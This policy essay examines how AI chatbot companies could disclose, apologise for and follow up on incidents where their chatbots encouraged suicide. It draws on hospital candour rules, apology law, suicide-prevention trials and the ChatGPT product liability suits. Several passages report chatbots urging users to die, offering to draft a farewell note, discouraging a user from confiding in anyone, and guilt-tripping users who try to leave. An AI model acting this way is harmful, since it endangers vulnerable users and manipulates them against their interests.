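The regulation, set out in full in CQC's *Regulations for service providers and managers*, applies to a "notifiable safety incident". In an NHS hospital, this means something unintended or unexpected during care that, in a health professional's reasonable opinion, has led or could lead to death, severe or moderate harm, or psychological harm lasting at least 28 days. The test is narrower for other providers, such as care homes, where the harm must generally appear to have happened already or the person must need treatment to prevent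 it.

The NHS version would suit chatbots better because a reply that urges suicide could lead to death even if the user is unharmed when they close the app. A company that waited to see whether harm followed might be too late to help.

The words "unintended or unexpected" would cause more trouble, and a similar duty for chatbots should leave them out. CQC's *Regulation 20* (2022) explains that an incident may not qualify if the treatment went as intended and expected, even if it did harm. That makes sense for a side effect the surgeon discussed beforehand. But Glimpse AI defended its chatbot's freedom of expression when Al Nowatzki complained, and a company with that attitude could argue that the chatbot was working as designed.

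As soon as reasonably practicable after learning of an incident, a hospital must tell the patient in person and offer reasonable support. Whoever speaks to the patient gives a true account of everything the hospital knows that day, explains what further enquiries seem appropriate, and apologises. The hospital keeps a written record, then writes to the patient with the same account, another apology and the results of the enquiries. If the patient can't be found or doesn't want to talk, the hospital records its attempts. CQC's *What you must do when you discover a notifiable safety incident* says the hospital must still investigate.

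The support can include an interpreter, an advocate, or help finding mental health services or a bereavement charity. If the patient has died, the hospital deals with whoever lawfully acts for them. The hospital would tell an adult in Viktoria's position directly, and would involve her mother only if the patient agreed.

The most useful part of the regulation for a chatbot company is the requirement that hospitals give two accounts, one before the investigation ends and another to report its results. OpenAI, for example, had given Viktoria's family no results after four months. The regulation also leaves room for delay, because it doesn't set a fixed number of days for reporting results.

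Compliance with the duty of candour seems poor. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Findings of the call for evidence on the statutory duty of candour* (2024) drew on 261 responses, and only 23% of those who answered the question thought providers complied correctly. The figure was 4% among patients and zero among family members. People with a grievance are more likely to respond to such a survey, so the true rate of compliance may be much higher. Some respondents also complained of template letters that felt impersonal. A chatbot company could easily make this worse by using its own product to write thousands of warm, individually worded letters that no employee has read.

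The CQC can fine or prosecute a provider that breaks the rules, or cancel its registration. *British lawmakers approve Hillsborough Law to stop official cover-ups after tragedies* (Lawless, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the House of Commons unanimously backed a wider duty of candour, for public officials, and sent it to the House of Lords. This duty is aimed at the police and other public bodies, so it would do little for someone harmed by a private company's chatbot.

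### Disclosure with an offer of money

US hospitals with a communication-and-resolution programme tell patients about harm, investigate it, explain the findings and offer compensation if the care was at fault. The University of Michigan's health system started the best-known programme in July 2001. Before then, it usually handed claims to a defence lawyer. Under the programme, it admits fault and makes an offer if its investigation finds an error. If it finds none, it explains why and defends itself vigorously.

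*Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) compared 1,131 claims from before and after the program began.

| University of Michigan | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per month, per 100,000 patient visits and discharges | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits per month, per 100,000 patient visits and discharges | 2.13 | 0.75 |
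| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |
| Average cost of a lawsuit | $405,921 | $228,308 |
| Closed claims that ended in compensation | 50.5% | 42.8% |

(The "after" figures in the first two rows start in February 2003, when the programme was fully running. The others start in July 2001.)

The study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were falling across Michigan in the later years. The health system also employed most of its doctors and owned its insurer, which made it easier to accept blame on everyone's behalf. So the results don't prove that candour reduced lawsuits, but they are good evidence that a hospital can be candid without causing a surge in lawsuits.

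The last row of the table shows that paid claims fell from about 53 a year to 32, which may mean that some injured patients went without compensation. Kachalia and colleagues suggest several benign reasons for the fall, including safer care and patients who were satisfied with an honest explanation, but they acknowledge that disclosure with an offer may not always get compensation to injured patients. They measured the hospital's costs, not whether patients were better off.

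Michelle Mello and colleagues (2017) followed cases at two academic medical centres and two community hospitals in Massachusetts between 2013 and 2015. About 91% of the events did not meet the criteria for compensation, the median payment in the rest was $75,000, and only 5% of events led to a claim or lawsuit. In 2018 Kachalia and others compared trends at the four hospitals with trends at similar hospitals that had no programme. New claims and legal costs improved at some of the four, most other measures showed no clear change, and nothing got worse. This is better evidence than Michigan's because it includes comparison hospitals, and the benefits look smaller.

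Patients' accounts are less positive. Jennifer Moore and colleagues (2017) interviewed 30 patients and relatives who had been through such programmes at three hospitals. Eighteen described the experience as positive overall. The interviewees badly wanted to know what the hospital had done to stop the same thing happening again, but 24 of the 30 said they had not been told. Thirty people can't represent every injured patient, but these hospitals had committed themselves to openness, and giving patients this information would have been the easiest part of that commitment.

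Character.AI's settlements came without any published explanation of what happened. Under the hospital model, the explanation comes before the offer of money, so a family can judge whether the offer is fair.

### When an apology reveals a claim

Most American states have tried to encourage apologies by keeping them out of malpractice trials. In *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (2019), McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi tested whether this reduces litigation, using a national insurer's claims records from 2004 to 2011 covering about 90% of the doctors in one specialty. The laws made little difference for doctors who regularly performed surgery. For doctors who did not, the laws raised the average payment and increased the chance of a lawsuit to almost one and a half times the national average.

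The likely reason is that surgical patients already have some idea of what can go wrong, while other patients may first learn of a mistake from the apology. This is an inference from the pattern of claims, since the researchers studied the effect of laws and could not see who apologised or what they said. The result is also compatible with Michigan's, because a hospital programme adds an investigation, trained staff and an offer of compensation, while an apology law may produce only an awkward apology.

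Chatbot users are more like the second group of patients. Many won't know that a reply was a malfunction, so a company that tells them should expect more lawsuits. Those lawsuits would cost it money, but that is a bad reason to stay silent, because silence would save money only by keeping people from learning that they might have a claim.

Arbel and Kaplan (2016) have almost the opposite worry in *Tort Reform through the Back Door*. They argue that companies can train staff to give cheap, effective apologies, which lead victims to forgive and settle for a fraction of what they are owed. The company then has less reason to prevent the next accident, they argue, because it is "better to be sorry than safe". The studies they rely on found lower payments in states with apology laws, though McMichael's group had fuller data, including claims that ended in no payment.

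Both effects could occur, depending on whether the victim already knew about the fault. Arbel and Kaplan's concern is serious for a company whose product is persuasive text. The company should never require a person to give up a claim in exchange for an apology, and it should tell them how to get independent advice.

### What an adequate apology contains

*The Failure of "Sorry"* (McMichael, 2019) quotes the psychiatrist Aaron Lazare, who defined an apology at its simplest as acknowledging responsibility for an offence and expressing remorse. A fuller apology also explains what happened and offers some kind of repair. Roy Lewicki and colleagues (2016) asked 755 people to rate apologies that combined different parts. Acknowledging responsibility mattered most, followed by an offer of repair, and asking for forgiveness mattered least. The offence was an accountant's mistake on a tax return,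 which is very different from a suicide. The ranking is still plausible for a grieving family, whom a company should not ask for forgiveness.

Expressing sympathy without taking responsibility can be worse than not apologising at all. The legal scholar Jennifer Robbennolt (2003) asked 145 people to imagine that a cyclist had injured them and offered to settle. With no apology, 52% were inclined to accept the offer. When the cyclist took responsibility, 73% were, but when he only expressed sympathy the figure fell to 35%, and many people became unsure. Plaintiff Magazine's *Defense apologies at trial*, written for plaintiffs' lawyers, describes mere sympathy as a "botched apology". That description is fair when the sympathy comes from the company whose chatbot wrote the messages, though it is too harsh for a neighbour's condolences, which aren't meant as an apology.

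| Statement | Regret | Calls the replies wrong | Explains the cause | Offers repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, after Adam Raine's parents sued | "Deeply saddened"; "heartbreaking cases" | No | In general terms: safeguards can weaken in long chats | Changes for future users |
| OpenAI's support team, to Viktoria's mother | None that the BBC quoted | Yes | No | A review, with no reported result |
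| Google, after Gemini's "please die" | No | Yes | No | Action to prevent similar replies |

OpenAI's words about Adam's death were probably sincere, but a stranger could have been just as saddened by it, and a death can be heartbreaking without anyone having done anything wrong. The words would even meet the English regulation's definition of an apology, which is only "an expression of sorrow or regret". An English hospital, however, must also give the facts, which keep the apology from being a platitude.

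A company that doesn't know whether its chatbot contributed to a death can still apologise for what the chatbot said. After checking the log, it might write to a family, making no claim about why their son died: "Our chatbot offered to help your son write a farewell note. It should never have done that. We trained it and released it, so that failure is ours, and we are sorry. We don't yet know why the chatbot did this. We will write again by 1 October, whatever we find."

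### What a company can safely admit

OpenAI, Google and Character.AI are all based in California, whose apology rule is broader than most because it isn't limited to health care. Under *Evidence Code section 1160* (Public.Law), a plaintiff can't use an expression of sympathy for someone's pain, suffering or death after an accident as evidence of liability. McMichael cites a count of six states with general laws like this, including Texas and Florida, and 30 others that protected only health care providers. Tennessee's *Rule 409.1* (Tennessee Courts) has almost the same wording as California's.

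An AI company could plausibly use the California rule, within limits. The rule protects words addressed to the injured person or their family, so a private letter is more likely to be protected than a statement to the press. An "accident" must have caused injury or death, so it is unclear whether the rule applies when a user was frightened but not physically injured. The accident also can't result from a party's wilful action, and Adam Raine's parents now allege intentional misconduct.

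More importantly, California's rules don't protect statements of fault. "We are so sorry for your loss" would be inadmissible as evidence of liability, but "our chatbot should never have written that" could be admitted. An AI provider that apologises adequately, by admitting fault, therefore takes a legal risk that it would avoid by only expressing sympathy. A handful of states, including Colorado and Georgia, also protect admissions of error, but only those made by health care providers.

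A company there could also make a frank admission alongside a settlement offer, as Michigan does. Under *Evidence Code section 1152* (Public.Law), what a party says while negotiating a settlement can't be used to prove its liability for the loss. This option helps only people who are negotiating, not users who just want to know what happened.

English law gives more protection to companies that apologise. CQC tells care providers that an apology is not an admission of liability, and under the Compensation Act 2006 an apology in any industry is not by itself an admission of negligence. In either country, the legal risk of admitting that a chatbot's reply was wrong is smaller than it looks, because the transcript will usually be in evidence for a jury to read.

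### Whether a chatbot can apologise

Research on apologies by machines mostly concerns small mistakes. In an online experiment with 37 people, Amama Mahmood and colleagues (2022) found that a voice assistant that accepted blame and apologised seriously seemed more intelligent and likeable than one that blamed something else. Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert (2023) had 240 people work with a simulated robot that repeatedly made errors. Apologies, explanations and promises could not fully restore their trust. Ella Glikson and Omri Asscher (2023) found that when people knew someone had used an AI tool to help them apologise, they thought the apology less authentic and were less willing to forgive.

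These experiments suggest that a chatbot's apology can make people like the chatbot more. That is harmless after a wrong shopping order, but it could be dangerous after a chatbot has told a user to kill themselves, because the user may go back to confiding in it. None of the experiments involved anything like encouragement to die, so we can't infer from them how a suicidal user would react.

A chatbot's apology also lacks what people in Lewicki's study valued most. The chatbot can generate "I take full responsibility", but it can't pay for treatment, open an investigation or decide to retrain itself. The app can retract the harmful reply at once, but the apology has to come from a person with the authority to take those steps. The English regulation reflects this by requiring a representative of the healthcare provider to give the news.

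### What psychotherapists have learned about harm

Psychotherapy is closer to a chatbot conversation than surgery is, and therapists are bad at noticing when they are doing harm. Corinne Hannan and colleagues (2005) asked therapists to predict which of 550 clients would finish therapy worse off than they started. The therapists named three, only one of whom was among the 40 who got worse. A statistical method using clients' regular questionnaires identified most of the 40.

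In a survey of 14,587 people who had received psychological treatment in England and Wales, Mike Crawford and colleagues (2016) found that about one in 20 reported lasting bad effects. Some would have got worse anyway, so treatment did not cause all of this harm. But even with supervision and years of training, therapists still need to ask clients directly whether therapy is hurting them. A chatbot company has even less reason to assume that a user who keeps coming back is doing well. It could ask users a day or two after a conversation about suicide whether anything the chatbot wrote had made things worse.

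Therapists call a breakdown in the working relationship a rupture. Some clients complain openly, while others go quiet or become oddly agreeable, which is easier to miss. To repair the rupture, the therapist raises the problem, listens without getting defensive, acknowledges their own part and changes something about the work. Catherine Eubanks and colleagues (2018) combined 11 studies with 1,314 patients and found that successful repairs were correlated with better outcomes (0.29). The repairs may not be the cause, because patients who are already improving may find it easier to repair a rupture. Training therapists in repair had no clear effect across six studies.

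The steps are good guidance for the employee who contacts a harmed user, especially the one about not getting defensive. A therapist repairs the relationship because the treatment depends on it, but a chatbot company that did the same would be winning back a customer. The company should care much more about whether the user is still willing to ask anyone for help.

### What doesn't carry over from hospitals

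Hospitals have clinicians who can judge how serious an incident was and sit down with the patient afterwards, whereas a chatbot company usually has a support desk. The company could employ clinicians to read transcripts and call users by phone or video, but they would be meeting the user for the first time, at a bad moment and without medical records. They would need to be able to refer the user to local care.

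Courts have long accepted that hospitals owe their patients a duty of care, but they are still working out what chatbot companies owe their users. No regulator can strike a chatbot company off a register for failing to apologise. But Michigan's programme was voluntary, and a chatbot company can also choose to be honest without a court order.

Scale is a weaker excuse for not telling users about harm than it first seems. The NHS in England has an estimated 600 million patient contacts a year, but it employs more than 1.3 million full-time-equivalent staff. In 2008 risk managers at a single health system, Michigan's, received 15,650 reports of incidents and concerns, or about 300 a week. Spending two hours of staff time on each of the 1,080 harmful conversations a week that the classifier caught in the earlier illustration would take about 54 full-time employees. Reaching the users would be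 harder than paying the staff, because a chatbot company may have only an email address, while a hospital knows its patients' names and next of kin.

It is usually harder to prove that a chatbot caused harm than that surgery did. When a surgeon removes the wrong kidney, there is little doubt about the cause of the injury, but a suicidal user may have been ill for years before opening the app. The NHS threshold partly allows for this, since a professional only has to believe that the incident could lead to serious harm. But a death counts only if it relates directly to the incident "rather than to the natural course of the service ...". A chatbot company could dispute that link in almost every suicide. A duty written for chatbots should instead apply as soon as a reviewer confirms what the chatbot wrote.

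## Follow-up after a suicidal crisis: what trials show

A hospital may investigate, apologise and then never contact the patient again. This can be dangerous after a suicide attempt, because the risk of another attempt is high and only about a third of people receive outpatient treatment (Homan, Marciniak and colleagues, 2026, *Effectiveness of brief interventions and contacts after suicide attempt*). Researchers have been testing phone calls, letters and other simple forms of contact since 1969. None of the trials involved a chatbot, but their results are a useful guide for a chatbot provider that wants to check on a user after an incident.

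### A safety plan and phone calls

A safety plan is a short list that a person writes with a clinician and uses when suicidal thoughts return. It has six steps. The person writes down the warning signs of a crisis, then things they can do alone to get through it, then people and places that take their mind off it. They then list friends or relatives they can ask for help, followed by professionals and crisis lines. The last step is to make their surroundings safer, usually by putting the method they have thought about out of reach.

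Barbara Stanley and colleagues (2018) studied safety plans in nine emergency departments for US veterans. At five of them, 1,186 suicidal patients made a plan before going home and then received at least two phone calls. The caller checked their risk, went over the plan and encouraged them to start treatment. The other four departments gave 454 similar patients their usual care. Over the next six months, 3.0% of patients who got the plan and calls showed suicidal behaviour, compared with 5.3% of those who got usual care, a difference of about one person in 44. The patients with plans also had about twice the odds of attending a mental health appointment.

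The researchers did not randomly assign patients to the two groups, so differences between the hospitals may explain some of the difference in results. The five hospitals that offered safety plans might have had more motivated staff or better clinics nearby. The study also can't separate the effect of the plan from the effect of the calls.

Brown University (2017) describes a trial at eight other hospitals, where nearly 1,400 suicidal emergency patients received either usual care or a combination of screening, safety planning and regular calls. The combination lowered the risk of another attempt by 20%, and the total number of attempts fell by 30%. But the trial had a similar weakness, because the hospitals switched from one approach to the next over time, so other changes could have contributed. A middle phase with better screening but no follow-up made almost no difference, which is discouraging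 for companies that respond to incidents only by improving their classifiers.

The best evidence comes from American jails. In *Safety Planning vs Standard Care for Suicide Prevention After Pretrial Jail Detention*, Weinstock, Jones and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 800 detainees who had recently attempted suicide or intended to into two groups. Everyone received monitoring and emergency referrals. One half also made a safety plan in jail and were offered calls from the same clinician for six months after release. Among the 655 people who were released, the safety-plan group had 42% fewer suicide attempts, related hospital stays and other suicidal acts in the following year (1.82 per person, compared with 3.11). The group had 55% fewer suicide attempts when these were counted separately.

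However, almost the same share of each group had no such event during the year (45.3% with the plan and 46.6% without). The benefit came mainly from fewer people having many events. In the safety-plan group, 3.5% had ten or more, compared with 8.6% of the others. Nearly nine in ten participants had attempted suicide before, so the results may not apply to a chatbot user who never has. Encouragingly for providers, participants took part in only 2.4 calls on average, so the programme didn't depend on months of intensive contact.

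A provider should also make follow-up a required task. *National rollout of a brief suicide prevention program for veterans shows high success rates* (Dolan, 2026) reports that US veterans' clinics offered safety planning to 69% of 86,913 patients with recent suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Where policy required a plan, 98% of patients completed one on time. The study didn't measure the quality of the plans or whether they prevented suicides.

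### Letters, postcards and texts

Caring messages, which express concern and ask for nothing in return, are simpler than safety plans. The psychiatrist Jerome Motto tested them with people who had left psychiatric hospitals in San Francisco and then refused or dropped out of treatment (Motto and Bostrom, 2001, *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Postcrisis Suicide Prevention*). The researcher who had interviewed each patient in hospital wrote to them monthly at first, then less often. A typical letter said "we hope things are going well for you" and invited a reply.

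After two years, about 1.7% of those who got letters had died by suicide, compared with 3.6% of those who didn't. That difference was statistically significant only because Motto and Bostrom used a one-sided test, which counts only a fall in suicides as evidence. The gap then narrowed, and 25 of the 389 people who got letters died by suicide over 15 years, compared with 26 of the 454 who didn't. The early result is still striking for letters of two sentences, but it is too fragile to establish that they save lives.

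Later researchers tried cheaper and faster messages. Gregory Carter and colleagues (2005) sent postcards to Australian hospital patients who had harmed themselves. Katherine Comtois and colleagues (2019) sent texts to American soldiers and Marines at risk of suicide. *Caring E-mails for Military and Veteran Suicide Prevention* (2019) reports a trial that followed 1,318 psychiatric inpatients.

| Trial | Messages | Outcome | With messages | Without |
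|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motto and Bostrom | 24 letters over five years | Suicide within five years | 15 of 389 (3.9%) | 21 of 454 (4.6%) |
| Carter and colleagues | 8 postcards over a year | Repeated self-harm within a year | 57 of 378 (15.1%) | 68 of 394 (17.3%) |
| Comtois and colleagues | 11 texts over a year | Suicide attempt within a year | 21 of 233 (9.0%) | 34 of 228 (14.9%) |
| *Caring E-mails* | 13 emails over two years | Suicide within two years | 3 | 7 |

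The difference in Carter's row could easily be due to chance. But the postcard group had 101 repeat episodes, compared with 192 in the other group, so the cards may have helped people who would otherwise have harmed themselves several times. Allison Milner and colleagues (2015) found the same pattern when they combined trials of brief contact. The contact had no clear effect on whether people harmed themselves again, but it reduced the number of repeat episodes per person by about a third.

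The text messages appear most effective in the table, but suicide attempts were not the trial's main outcome. Task & Purpose's *Yes, your supportive texts to your battle buddy actually help prevent military suicide* reports no meaningful difference in hospital stays, medical evacuations or current suicidal thoughts, and only 70% of participants completed the final assessments. The email trial had too few suicides to draw any conclusion, and hospital readmissions did not differ significantly. This is disappointing for chatbot companies, because an email address is often the only contact information they have for a user.

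The closest match to a chatbot provider is probably the Veterans Crisis Line, which sent nine letters over a year to callers its staff had never met. Researchers randomly assigned more than 100,000 callers to receive letters signed by either a clinician or a fellow veteran. The Incidental Economist's *Caring Letters Sent by a Clinician or Peer to At-Risk Veterans* reports that 7.6% and 7.4%, respectively, attempted suicide within a year, so the signature made almost no difference. A separate, non-randomised comparison with callers who got no letters found no reduction in attempts. But UW Medicine's *Caring letters show mixed results for veterans in crisis* reports that the letters led callers to use more mental health care. Getting a user to see a clinician is therefore a more realistic aim for a provider's messages than preventing suicide attempts directly.

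Homan and colleagues combined 23 trials of brief therapy, safety plans, calls and messages and found that these interventions reduced the odds of another suicide attempt by 28%. If 15 in 100 people would otherwise have made another attempt, about 11 would do so with the extra contact. The true benefit could be smaller, because adjusting for small unfavourable trials that may have gone unpublished shrank the reduction to 16%, which was not statistically significant. However, the researchers consider that adjustment unreliable when trials differ as much as these did. They could not estimate the separate effect of remote messages and calls. Everyone in the trials had already attempted suicide, but many users will not have made an attempt when a chatbot encourages them to.

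### Calls from crisis lines

Crisis lines can phone people back in the days after a first call, if the caller agrees. Madelyn Gould, an epidemiologist at Columbia University, and colleagues (2018) interviewed 550 suicidal callers to the main US crisis line who had received such follow-up. Almost 80% said the calls had stopped them from killing themselves, and 91% said the calls had helped keep them safe. These figures are high, but the study had no comparison group, and people who agree to a follow-up call and then to an interview are likely to be grateful.

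Reviews cautiously support follow-up. Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner, in *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, call the research limited but recommend that crisis lines offer follow-up. *Suicide Prevention and Follow-Up Services* describes a French trial of 605 patients in which a single phone call one or three months after a suicide attempt made no significant difference. A first call after a month may be too late for many people.

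Crisis lines already have people trained to make follow-up calls. A chatbot company could pay a crisis line to follow up with users who agree, which would probably be safer than training its own support staff.

### Asking about suicide

A company might avoid the subject of suicide for fear of putting the idea in someone's head. *Research on the pathophysiology, treatment, and prevention of suicide* describes a 2015 survey in which 65% of research ethics committee members had a similar concern, that suicide research could worsen participants' risk.

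Studies have found no sign that asking people about suicide causes suicidal thoughts. Gould and colleagues (2005) surveyed 2,342 high school students in New York State and asked a randomly chosen half about suicide. Two days later, 4.7% of those asked about suicide reported suicidal thoughts since the survey, compared with 3.9% of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. Among students who were depressed or had attempted suicide before, those asked about suicide seemed less distressed than those who were not. *Assessing the Need for Mental Health Support From Free-Text Responses* cites several reviews and meta-analyses that also found no sign of harm from asking.

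An employee or counsellor can therefore ask a user directly whether they are thinking about suicide. But these studies tested plain questions, so they don't show that it is safe to resend the chatbot's arguments for dying. The follow-up message should ask how the person is now and leave out the chatbot's earlier replies.

### What a provider could send

After an incident, the company should contact the user at least once to say that the chatbot's reply was wrong, because the user is owed that information. It should send further messages only with the user's permission, which it can request in the first message.

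The follow-up message should come from a named employee or, better, a counsellor at a partner organisation, and never from the chatbot's character. In most of these trials, the sender was a hospital or someone who had met the patient. According to the Military Suicide Research Consortium's *Military Continuity Project (MCP)*, the texts came from a clinician who had got to know each soldier at the start of the study. A chatbot company can't copy that, but it can have the same person write each time.

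The first days matter most. For *Navigating self-injury in a digital world*, Ramirez, Barnas and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 adolescents who self-injured, and they had a sensible rule for responding to risk. If an email or questionnaire suggested a suicide risk, the participant would immediately receive crisis contacts, and a trained researcher would phone within one business day. For the months afterwards, a provider could adapt the schedule in *Caring Text Messages for Suicide Prevention in Urban American Indian Youth*, which starts with three daily texts and moves to weekly, fortnightly and then monthly ones. Daily messages from a company may be too many, so I would start with the weekly ones.

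A follow-up text should be short and ask nothing of the user. Some wording that works for a clinic would sound false from the company at fault. *Managed care updates of subscriber jail release to prompt community suicide prevention*, a trial plan for messages from a health insurance organisation, includes the line "you matter to us". A user may find that hard to believe from a company whose chatbot told them to die. A plainer version might read: "Hello Sam, this is Maria from the safety team. I wrote last week about what went wrong, and I hope things have been a bit easier since. You don't need to answer, but if you do, I'll read it. Reply STOP and I won't write again." It doesn't mention suicide, because somebody else might see it on the phone's screen.

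Only 11 of the 389 people in Motto's trial asked him to stop writing, so a provider that makes it easy to opt out should lose few of the people it wants to reach. About a quarter wrote back appreciatively, and some later asked the letter-writer to help them return to treatment because they were embarrassed at having refused it. This kind of help is only possible if a person reads the replies. An automatic answer should give a crisis number and say when someone will read the message.

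The staffing is affordable. In the earlier illustration, a classifier caught 1,080 harmful conversations a week. If every affected user agreed to 11 messages over a year, the company would eventually be sending about 11,900 a week. If one in ten messages got a reply that took 15 minutes to handle, the company would need about eight full-time employees to answer them.

### Whether users would want to hear from the company

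No trial that Homan and colleagues list appears to have tested messages from an organisation that had harmed the recipient. A provider therefore can't tell from the existing results whether messages expressing concern would comfort or anger its users.

A follow-up message from a chatbot's provider could comfort users or distress them. MDedge's *What Effect Can a 'Caring Message' Intervention Have?* reports that veterans felt appreciated and cared for, and that even some who doubted the letters were useful kept them. But those veterans had phoned a service that tried to help. A chatbot user may feel watched, or suspect that the company is trying to avoid a lawsuit. Someone who felt close to the chatbot may be upset to hear a stranger call its replies harmful.

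A provider could find out by randomly assigning consenting users to receive messages from its own staff or from an independent crisis service. Everyone would still get the retraction and immediate help. The trial would need about 1,500 users to detect a doubling of the opt-out rate from 3% to 6%. Outside researchers should run it and also measure distress and use of care. Until such a trial is done, the independent service is the safer choice, with the company's role stated openly.

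### When follow-up brings people back to the app

Companies already message inactive users, usually to win them back. Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2025) examined 1,200 goodbyes to companion chatbots and found that in more than a third of cases the chatbot responded with emotional manipulation, such as guilt. A safety message could easily draw users back too, even if nobody intended it to, because a user who taps the notification may return to the same companion that encouraged them to die.

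Follow-up should reach people by text, email or phone, with no discount offers or links to the chatbot. The marketing team shouldn't know who receives it, and the company should stop sending those users promotional messages. It should judge the programme by whether people felt safer or got help. If managers also count how many returned to the app, staff will eventually start writing messages to bring them back.

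### Taking the conversation to a clinician

A clinician may not know that a patient has been discussing suicide with a chatbot. Psychiatric Times' *The Trial of ChatGPT* (2025) advises psychiatrists to ask patients whether they use chatbots, whether they have ever asked one about suicide, and whether they have told it things they haven't told their doctor or family. Patients who are willing can then go through the transcript with the psychiatrist. This advice is not based on a trial.

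The conversation could be especially useful for writing a safety plan. It may show which warning signs came before the crisis and whom the user thought of calling. If the chatbot discussed a method, the clinician needs to know which one, because the last step of the plan is to put it out of reach. The clinician should also know if the chatbot discouraged the user from confiding in anyone, as happened in Viktoria's case.

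The provider's summary for the clinician should fit on one page and give the dates, what the user wrote about their plans, what the chatbot encouraged and whether it gave a method. A trained employee should check the summary against the chat log. The user should see what it covers, be able to remove unrelated private matters, and decide who receives it. They should also know that it may become part of their medical record. If the user has no clinician, the provider first has to help them find one.

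### Families after a death

People who lose someone to suicide are at greater risk themselves. Alexandra Pitman and colleagues (2016) surveyed 3,432 bereaved young adults at UK universities. Those bereaved by suicide had 65% higher odds of attempting suicide after the loss than those bereaved by a sudden natural death.

There is less evidence on how to help people bereaved by suicide than on how to help people who survive a crisis. Marieke de Groot and colleagues (2007) tested four counselling sessions with a psychiatric nurse in a randomised trial of 122 relatives and spouses. The sessions did not reduce depression, suicidal thoughts or severe, lasting grief, but people who received them seemed less likely to feel they were to blame. Julie Cerel and Frank Campbell (2008) studied a Louisiana service that sends trained volunteers, some of them bereaved by suicide, to families soon after a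 death. Relatives who had a visit sought help after an average of 48 days, compared with 97 days for others. The families weren't randomly assigned, but the result suggests it is better to offer families support than to wait for them to look for it.

A provider shouldn't send its own staff to the family's home. It can pay for an independent bereavement service that the family chooses, without asking them to give up any legal claim. A counsellor could be with them when they read the account of what the chatbot wrote. The provider should also avoid suggesting, as OpenAI's court answer in the Raine case did, that relatives ought to have noticed, because many will already be blaming themselves.

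A provider doesn't need a counsellor to handle a user's account after a death. As soon as it learns that the user has died, it should preserve the account's records, cancel the subscription and turn off all automatic messages, so that no parent finds a message on their child's phone from the chatbot asking where the child has been.

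## The ChatGPT product liability cases: must a maker warn about dangers found later?

Hospitals and crisis services offer useful models for a chatbot company, but their rules don't bind it, while American product liability law might. In February 2026 a California court began grouping lawsuits over ChatGPT before a single judge in San Francisco. Most of the claims are about how OpenAI designed ChatGPT and what it told people before they were harmed. But the law also has rules for a company that discovers a danger after people have started using its product.

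### The cases in San Francisco

The lawsuits are grouped as the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, or JCCP 5431. One judge handles the shared legal questions and the exchange of evidence, while each lawsuit keeps its own plaintiffs and facts. The group began with a request covering eight cases. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), five of the eight concerned the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. Living users, including Allan Brooks, brought the other three.

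San Francisco Superior Court added four more cases when it approved the request. OpenAI supported the grouping, but Adam Raine's parents and the bank suing on behalf of Suzanne Adams's estate opposed it. They may have feared delay, and the order did halt most work on the cases until a permanent judge took over. By 1 December there were 33 lawsuits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). More are likely. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counted eight suits by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs in one week of October, though the states sued outside this group.

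The families' claims look much alike. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed by a bereaved mother, accuses OpenAI of defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. Under strict liability, a company must pay for harm from a defective product even if it was careful, whereas negligence requires the plaintiff to show carelessness. Carrier also sues for wrongful death and under California's unfair competition law.

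Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), brought by a living user, adds a claim of negligent undertaking to those made in earlier cases. Under this rule, someone who takes on a task to protect another person has to do it carefully, even if they had no duty to take it on. The rule could easily apply to a company's response after an incident. For example, when OpenAI promised Viktoria's mother an urgent safety review, the family might reasonably have relied on that promise. They would still have to show that a careless review, or the lack of one, led to physical harm.

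Judge Ethan Schulman has so far been organising the litigation. In August 2026 he approved four lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs, who are also suing Microsoft, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Press coverage up to early December reports no ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product, whether free speech protects its replies, or whether OpenAI is liable for anyone's death.

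A federal court could answer some of these questions first. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused OpenAI's request to pause a related case about Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself. Courthouse News reports that the judge accused OpenAI of repeatedly misstating the law in the request.

### Warning people after the sale

In 1953 General Motors learned that the power brakes on some new Buicks could fail. It sent repair kits to its dealers, who were to fix the cars as they came in, but it did not tell the owners. A Buick with failed brakes then crushed a mechanic's leg. In 1959 the Michigan Supreme Court held that General Motors should have warned owners promptly once it knew of the danger. A chatbot company that improves its model without telling the people who used the old one is doing something similar.

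The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors, summarises rules like this in its Restatements. They are influential, but they bind a court only if the state has adopted them. Section 10 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) makes a seller liable for harm caused by its failure to warn after a sale, if a reasonable seller would have warned. A reasonable seller would do so when all four of these conditions hold:

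1. The seller knows, or reasonably should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm.
2. The seller can identify the people to warn and can reasonably assume that they don't know about the risk.
3. A warning can reach those people, and they can act on it.
4. The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning.

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long conversations, so it would struggle to deny that it knew of a risk after that date. It is harder to determine what the company should have known earlier. The Restatement's commentary expresses concern about the cost of requiring ordinary manufacturers to monitor their products indefinitely, though drug companies have long had to do so. That concern carries little weight for OpenAI, which already runs classifiers on ChatGPT conversations.

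The biggest difference between a chatbot company and a ladder maker is that the chatbot company can identify its users. OpenAI has accounts, email addresses and conversation logs, so it can identify everyone who used a faulty model, as well as those who received a reply encouraging self-harm. It can't reach people who chat without logging in, and a company that only builds the model would have to warn the companies whose apps use it instead.

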